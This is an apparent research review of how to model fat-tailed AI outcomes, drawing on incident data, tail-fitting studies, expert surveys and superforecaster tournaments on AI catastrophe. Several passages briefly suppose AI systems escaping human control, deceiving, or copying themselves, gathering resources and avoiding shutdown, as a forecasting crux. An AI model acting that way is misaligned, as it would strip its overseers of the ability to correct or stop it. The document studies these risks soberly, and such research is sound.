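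Economists often model the sizes of firms with a power law. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) used such a model, calibrated to the 50 largest economies, to study how the good and bad luck of individual firms affects whole economies. If all firms were small, their luck would mostly cancel out, but when the tail is fat enough, a few firms are so large that their luck affects national output.

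Concentrated private returns are weak evidence that society as a whole faces a heavy upper tail. A successful firm takes some of its sales from competitors, so its growth can leave total output almost unchanged. A new technology could make a few investors extremely rich while adding only modestly to economic growth.

### Steady growth

US output per head, by contrast, has grown at close to 1.9% a year since 1870. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses the same data series in its projection for AI. Growth stayed close to that path even as the country adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. These are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they changed many industries at once.

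Suppose a forecaster concludes from this that average growth over the next 50 years is uncertain, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. The economy's final size then has a sigma of 0.25. Its 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.73 and 1.38 times the median, and its mean is only 3% above the median, so three scenarios would describe her beliefs very well.

Anyone who expects AI to cause explosive growth therefore has to explain why it would differ from electricity. But four technologies are a small sample. If each had had a one-in-five chance of breaking the trend, there would still have been a 41% chance that none did. The forecaster's result also depends on the narrow range of growth rates she considers possible. Thin-tailed growth rates can produce fat-tailed totals, as Taleb points out about epidemics in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

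The United States is also a favourable example. Barro and Jin found two consumption disasters there in 137 years, while their average rate implies about five. The long trend hides five drops of at least 10% in US output per head. Output per head is a poor measure of other catastrophes. The 1918 influenza killed about 58.5 million people worldwide, by Cirillo and Taleb's central figure, yet US growth returned to its path.

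### Losses from AI systems

Insurers have started to study AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or moving money with little human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over those two years, although the data are noisy and cover a short period.

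The worst incidents seem to be getting worse. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues warn that losses "could become heavy-tailed", partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could hurt thousands of customers at once. They argue that a heavy tail might arise this way but have not measured one. If they are right, a base case built on the average incident could improve while the pessimistic case got worse.

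Actual insurance claims would be the best evidence, but AI agents have no claim histories yet, according to Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They simulated a portfolio of 25,000 insured tasks and used fixed rules to convert agents' recorded actions into dollar losses. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, checking risky actions in advance reduced the expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72%. That result may help an insurer design safeguards, but it can't show the natural tail of agent losses, because the researchers' rules set the size of the losses and the insurance contract caps each payout.

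Other researchers have fitted tails to language-model errors, for which data are plentiful. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had a classifier rate the toxicity of 30,000 replies from each of four models on a scale from 0 to 1. The first fits suggested very heavy tails, with alphas of roughly 0.8 to 1.1. But three of the four fits failed a statistical test, and one model's scores clustered just below the maximum of 1. When Zhou converted the scores to a logarithmic scale with no upper limit, the tails looked light.

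The change of scale explains part of this. Taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into an exponential one, as Cirillo and Taleb note when they criticize similar conversions. Unlike money or deaths, a toxicity score has no natural unit, so whether its tail is heavy depends partly on the scale the researcher chooses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of models' factual and other errors and found that the rate of severe errors varied about 20-fold between models. It warns, however, that its fitted slopes "are not a calibrated extrapolator."

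Records of AI incidents give even less information about the tail:

- *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates harms from 0 to 5. These ratings only rank the harms. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so they can't give an exponent for losses.
- *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 incidents and finds a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. However, the exponent describes the number of reports about each incident, which measures publicity.
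- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classed 96% of its self-driving car incidents as negligible or minor and only three as substantial, far too few to fit a tail.

### How few events fix the exponent

Only the extreme observations carry much information about a tail. For a common method of fitting, which Zhou uses, the standard error of the inverse of alpha is about

(1 + 1/alpha) / √n,

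where *n* is the number of observations in the tail. With Cirillo and Taleb's 25 epidemics and an inverse of 1.62, this gives 2.62 / 5 = 0.52, the same as their reported standard error. Halving it would take 100 epidemics of that size. At the average rate since 429 BC, the other 75 would take more than 7,000 years to occur.

AI researchers can generate extreme observations much faster, but they still need many. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in the inverse of alpha takes about 1,570 extreme observations from each of two models when both tails are light. In a pilot with 100 extreme observations per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the inverse by 0.28. With about 1,500, the difference shrank to 0.009.

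### Events of a new kind

A tail fitted to past events can be used to estimate how often an event will be larger than any on record, as long as the same process produces larger and smaller events. Seismologists make this assumption when they estimate the chance of an earthquake stronger than any in a region's history. The assumption is hard to check for rare disasters, but AI researchers can test it by comparing their estimates with data they held back.

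In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) scored eleven language models' replies to a small set of toxic prompts by the probability that each reply would begin with an offensive word. For each model, they extended a line through the highest scores to forecast the highest score in a much larger set. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error.

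One possible cause of such errors is a rare kind of input missing from the small set. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from real users will include about a hundred. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, a better method of extrapolation cannot solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models so that their worst scores became easier to forecast, an option that is not available for pandemics or wars. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments.

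Some events can also be missing from past data because few people want to cause them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a financial system with two types of attacker. Most want money, so they attack peripheral targets and leave the shared infrastructure working. A few want to destroy that infrastructure. Beyond a certain size, all losses come from the second type, and the size of ordinary thefts doesn't affect those losses. A curve fitted to past thefts would underestimate the worst case, however many thefts were recorded. The paper therefore recommends testing banks against imposed scenarios instead of scenarios fitted to past data.

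The same problem applies to the most extreme AI outcomes. An AI system escaping human control would differ in kind from a chatbot inventing a refund policy, so a forecaster could learn little about the probability of an escape from the distribution of chatbot errors.

### Events that leave no record

Barro and Jin note that economic data tend to be missing for the largest disasters, sometimes because the government had collapsed or was fighting a war. They think this has little effect on their estimate of alpha, since the missing events must be few, but it makes the simple average size of recorded disasters too low.

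Human extinction is the most extreme tail outcome, and its absence from the historical record can't by itself show that the chance of it was low. Anyone who compiles a list of past catastrophes must live in a world where none of them killed everyone, so the list would contain no human extinctions whether the annual chance had been one in a thousand or one in a billion. Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival can help estimate some natural risks. For example, craters on the Moon show how often large asteroids pass through this part of the solar system. There is no comparable record for AI.

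## What expert surveys show about the shape of AI outcomes

Forecasters who lack records often survey experts, who can at least consider events that have never happened. The answers can reveal a tail only if the questions let experts describe extreme outcomes. If an expert gives only a middle estimate, readers can't tell how far above or below it she thinks the outcome could fall. If she gives a probability for "more than a million deaths", readers learn how likely she thinks that is, but not how far beyond a million she thinks the toll could go.

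Four recent surveys asked different questions. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how good or bad very capable AI would be for humanity, and published the results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about growth, work and inequality in the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important a standing panel expects AI to be and when it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two of the surveys included superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

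| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Where the scale ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | "Extremely good" and "extremely bad" |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | More than 1 million deaths, or similar |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | 10% growth a year, when the answers are combined |
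| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, members of the public | "Technology of the epoch"; the year 2100 |

### Probabilities of extreme outcomes

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point. Each researcher divided 100% between five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey gave rapid growth in human flourishing as the example of an extremely good effect and human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

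About 64% of the researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Some may have given only 1% to each, but many gave more. Sixty-eight percent of all the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. The wide range of outcomes therefore reflects many researchers' own uncertainty as well as disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

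The median researcher gave 10% to the extremely good band and 5% to the extremely bad one, so optimistic and pessimistic scenarios drawn from these bands would not be equally likely. They also seem unlikely to be equal in size, because extinction is close to the worst thing that could happen to humanity, while rapid growth in human flourishing could mean anything from a few good decades to a transformed world.

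The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, nearly twice the median of 5%. High answers pulled the average up, since 38% of researchers gave 10% or more. The gap therefore reflects skew in the researchers' answers and doesn't measure skew in the outcomes themselves. The average is the right figure for a pooled distribution, which averages everyone's probabilities and so reflects their disagreement. The median doesn't reflect how worried the more worried half are. The average fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in the 2023 survey, while the median was 5% in both, as it had been in 2016.

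Knowing how to build AI doesn't make these researchers good forecasters. Only 15% of those invited took part, and about one in ten participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the answers were fairly stable across three wordings, with medians of 5% or 10%. Superforecasters have given much lower estimates.

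Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause harm at each of five severity levels by late 2030. The risks included false information, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation on a similar scale.

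If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so for 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They also warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move individual risks above or below 10%.

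Average severity can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competition (12.0% to 21.6%). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

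### The size of extreme outcomes

The top level in the Delphi study has no upper limit, so a 21.5% chance of reaching it covers very different outcomes. They range from events that could cost less than some recent natural disasters to human extinction.

If the level covered only deaths, and deaths followed a power law with an alpha of 0.62 (the estimate for epidemics), about 6% of the events that killed more than a million people would kill more than 100 million. With an alpha of 1.2, about 0.4% would. The 21.5% figure would then imply a 1.2% chance of more than 100 million deaths in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second, and the experts' answers are consistent with both.

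Different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that an authoritarian government that nobody could ever remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the scale covers only harms, it can't show whether AI's effects overall are skewed towards bad outcomes. A forecaster could use the scale to help choose a pessimistic scenario but would need other evidence for the optimistic one.

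The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's importance, whether good or bad, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, which leaves 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

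The levels are only ranks, and the panel did not estimate how much more impact each level means than the one before. Its answers are therefore compatible with a very skewed distribution of impact and with a fairly even one, although the probabilities are roughly balanced around level 8, with 30% below it and 35% above. If each level meant ten times as much impact as the one before, just as each step on the earthquake scale means ten times as much ground motion, level 10 would supply about 80% of AI's expected impact with only 11% of the probability. If each level meant only twice as much impact, level 10 would supply about 31%. Both figures count everything below level 8 as level 7.

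The panel now expects more impact than it did nine months earlier. Among people who answered the same question both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages count every step between levels as equal, so they don't measure how much the expected impact has grown.

### Arrival dates

A survey about dates can show skew directly because dates are measured in years. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75%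 by 2065.

If a forecaster used these three dates as her early, base and late cases, they would look only slightly lopsided. The early case is 11 years before the base case and the late case 15 years after it. But the dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Treating the median answers as one person's beliefs, we can multiply each probability by 0.8 to include that chance:

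- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100

The overall median is then about 2057, several years later than the 2050 that a reader would probably remember. The 75th percentile falls somewhere between 2065 and 2100, and the last fifth of the probability has no date. The distribution is strongly skewed towards late dates, almost entirely because of a possibility that the conditional dates exclude by design.

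The panel's dates may be too late. METR, a group that evaluates AI, measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed in May, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Grace and colleagues also found a long gap between the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance. The researchers they surveyed gave machines that could outperform people at every task a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the dates were 2037 and 2116. The median wait for the first milestone was 34 years when researchers were given years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked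 for years.

Part of the shape comes from the method. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's three answers and averaged the results. A gamma distribution always has a longer tail on the right, so the fit would have produced a late tail even for a researcher who had none in mind.

### Economic growth and work

Karger and colleagues asked for growth rates and employment figures, which make tails easier to measure than bands or levels. The survey took about eight hours on average, and respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.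 In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The economists' answers for 2050 are below. Growth is the average yearly rate over five years. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The probabilities are averages and the forecasts are medians.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Growth | Labour force participation |
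|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 58.3% |

The economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one point above their overall forecast. Weighting the three growth rates by their probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6%,

which is close to the 2.5% they gave for growth overall. Their forecast is therefore modest mainly because they doubt that even very capable AI would change growth much. In written explanations, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

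Assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert forecast 5.3% growth for 2050, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 3.5% for economists. No group's median came near the 30% that some writers on advanced AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues think people may have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently. The economists' median was 4.0% before the researchers weighted the sample, which had too few economists with long careers and too few in North America.

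The economists' ranges for growth are only mildly skewed. The medians of their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for 2050 were 0.4%, 2.5% and 5.0%. Assuming rapid AI progress, they were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%, so the upper end is 3.5 points above the middle and the lower end is 2.5 points below it. Optimistic and pessimistic growth scenarios at equal distances from the base case would represent these beliefs fairly well.

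The economists' forecasts for work are skewed the other way, towards lower participation. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 is 55.0%, with the lower percentile 9.5 points below that at 45.5% and the upper percentile 6 points above it at 61.0%. Superforecasters gave a similar median, but a quarter of them put their own 10th percentile at 15% or lower. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the people missing from the labour force in the economists' rapid scenario.

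Falling participation isn't necessarily a pessimistic outcome. The economists also expected the median household's real income to reach $100,000 in the rapid scenario, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast. A scenario with fewer workers and richer households could reasonably be considered better or worse than the base case, depending on how people who stopped working got their income.

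### How pooling and a growth cap change the tail

The medians above describe a typical economist, so they don't show how much economists disagree. To show this, Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's three percentiles and averaged the distributions. The pooled distributions are wider if progress is rapid. For growth in 2030, the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.7% and 4.6% overall, but 1.2% and 6.4% in the rapid scenario. The standard deviation is 1.5 points overall and 2.0 points in the rapid scenario. For 2050, it is 2.2 points overall and 2.7 points in the rapid scenario, where the 90th percentile is 8.4%.

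In the rapid scenario for 2030, the pooled growth forecast has a 90th percentile 3.0 points above the median and a 10th percentile 2.2 points below it. The researchers gave each person's forecast a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so this skew comes entirely from differences between people. If an economist believed that growth would probably be 3% but might be 20%, the normal distribution would lose most of that skew.

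The researchers also capped growth at 10%, because a few extreme forecasts could otherwise dominate the pooled variance. For rapid progress in 2050, about 5% of the economists' pooled probability and about 10% of the AI experts' lies above the cap. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% or more for this case, and a quarter put their own 90th percentile at about 16% or higher. The pooled distribution shows how much probability lies above 10% but treats 11% and 30% growth as the same.

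A check for errors may have trimmed the extremes a little more. Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to review forecasts that seemed inconsistent or implausible, including median growth forecasts below −2% or above 30%, but didn't require them to change their answers. They also removed some contradictory forecasts. Together, these steps lowered the economists' median for rapid progress in 2030 from 3.5% to 3.3%.

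Some people gave overall ranges that were too narrow given their own forecasts for the rapid scenario. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects it to make growth very uncertain can't consistently give a narrow range for growth overall. When Karger and colleagues analysed the variance, they dropped such cases, including 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 and 41% of the public's. Some of these contradictions may come from the fitted curves, but others suggest that people forget an unlikely scenario when they give an overall range.

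### If rapid progress meant 20% growth

The economists' small skew depends on their belief that rapid progress would barely change growth. Some economic models disagree. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. Suppose we keep the economists' probabilities and their growth rates for slow and moderate progress, but assume that rapid progress means 20% growth. The mean becomes

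0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 20 = 4.9%,

almost double the 2.6% from before. The median hardly moves. If growth within each scenario follows a bell curve with about the spread that the economists gave, the overall median rises from 2.6% to 2.9%. A reader who saw only the median would notice almost nothing, even though the forecaster now saw a 14% chance of an economy that doubled in less than four years. With the 10% cap, the mean would be 3.5%, so the cap would hide more than half of the increase.

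The gap between the mean and the median is larger for the size of the economy than for its growth rate. After 20 years at these rates, the economy would be 1.5 times its original size in the slow scenario, 1.7 times in the moderate one and 38 times in the rapid one. The median is 1.7 and the mean is 6.8, and the rapid scenario accounts for nearly 80% of that mean. A lognormal with a large sigma also has a mean far above its median, but here the gap comes from a single unlikely scenario.

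How useful it is to divide the future into scenarios also depends on how much growth we assume rapid AI progress would bring. Karger and colleagues treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and calculated that only about 5% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts came from uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Three scenarios based on the speed of AI progress would therefore leave out most of what these economists are unsure about. If rapid progress meant 20% growth, uncertainty about which scenario would occur would account for about 89% of the variance, and the scenarios would be a good summary.

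More confidence in rapid progress would not create a tail by itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, although critics have disputed how the question drew its scenarios. The growth forecasts changed much less, with the median for 2050 under rapid progress at 4.0%, compared with 3.5% in the main survey. For the economists, the main question is what rapid progress would do, and three scenarios that differ only in the speed of progress don't show that.

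### Rare disasters and the economists' percentiles

The surveys support skew most clearly where respondents could name an extreme outcome or reject the question's premise. AI researchers gave different probabilities to the two extremes, extinction and rapid flourishing. The panel's dates for AGI extend much further late than early once they include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and forecasts of labour force participation extend further down than up. None of these answers can show whether a tail is heavy. The economists' growth forecasts support neither a strong skew nor a heavy tail, and three scenarios with growth of 0.4%, 2.5% and 5.0% would represent the typical economist's view well.

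However, the economists' forecasts do not contradict the AI researchers' 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, because an event with a 5% probability may barely change the 10th and 90th percentiles. Suppose an economist expects growth of about 2.5% in 2050, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.2%, 2.5% and 4.8%. If she adds a 5% chance that AI will have destroyed the economy by then, the percentiles become −0.4%, 2.4% and 4.8%. A reader could easily mistake the change for a slightly gloomier view of ordinary recessions. At least one economist in the survey did consider such a disaster, writing that a loss of control over AI could destroy most of human civilisation.

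## Superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe and how far to trust them

A small chance of disaster may not show up in a range of growth forecasts, so researchers have to ask people directly how likely they think a disaster is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute did this on a large scale, bringing together superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk and rewarding them for persuading one another.

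### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who typically spent dozens of hours on it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Each participant first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then debated online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and could revise their forecasts.

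Prizes for accuracy are a weak incentive if forecasters must wait until 2100 to be paid, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. For years after 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored better the closer these predictions were to those groups' actual forecasts. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

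In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction is a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median chance that AI would cause each, according to 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
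| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups were closer on the total risk from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%.

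If a forecaster uses the 10th percentile as her pessimistic case, whether that case is an AI catastrophe could depend on which group she trusts. The AI experts give AI alone a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, so her pessimistic case would have to be one. The superforecasters' estimate is 2%, which is too low for an AI catastrophe to appear. She would leave out extinction whichever group she trusted.

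The estimates also fell faster with the death toll for nuclear weapons than for AI. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of the figure for AI. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. If the chance of exceeding a death toll fell as a power law, the AI figures would imply an alpha of about 0.75, not far from the 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics. But nobody asked the participants for a curve, and they may have thought that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill the rest. A forecaster choosing a worst scenario would write about nuclear war if she ranked risks by the chance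 of catastrophe, but about AI if she ranked them by the chance of extinction.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields, and those who finished the tournament may have been more worried than their colleagues. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

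Four months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the facts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The sceptics' low figures for 2100 can't be tested soon either, so the same explanation could apply to them.

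Participants who were better at predicting others' answers (those with better "reciprocal scores") gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). These figures deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. However, the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

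A follow-up survey was meant to separate the arrival of advanced AI from its effects. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median 0.225% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimates rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' corresponding medians were 2%, 6% and 7%. The gap for 2100 shrinks from about ninefold to sixfold when both groups assume that AGI arrives, so doubts about its arrival explain only part of the disagreement.

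### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
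| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the actual outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four outcomes. If we count them as roughly one question and compare each group's average probability instead, the factor is about 2.5.

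The experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

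Individual participants also failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Such tests are a poor guide to tails, because a method that always predicts no change will keep scoring well until something extreme happens. The participants' median forecast, however, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

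Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. These results are therefore weak grounds for preferring either group's figures for 2100. The results on the AI questions do count against any estimate that relies on slow progress. But by the superforecasters' own conditional forecasts, even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise their estimated chance of extinction only from about 0.2% to 1%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

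### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive debate, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

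Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

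Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the deadlock. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics did not expect to learn much from the question because they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, though they said it would raise their estimate of the risk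 from 0.1% to about 1%.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Both groups were also confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics therefore look like optimists in scenarios that end in 2100, but their pessimistic case looks much like the concerned group's in scenarios that run to 3000.

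The participants also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Some of this disagreement may not matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

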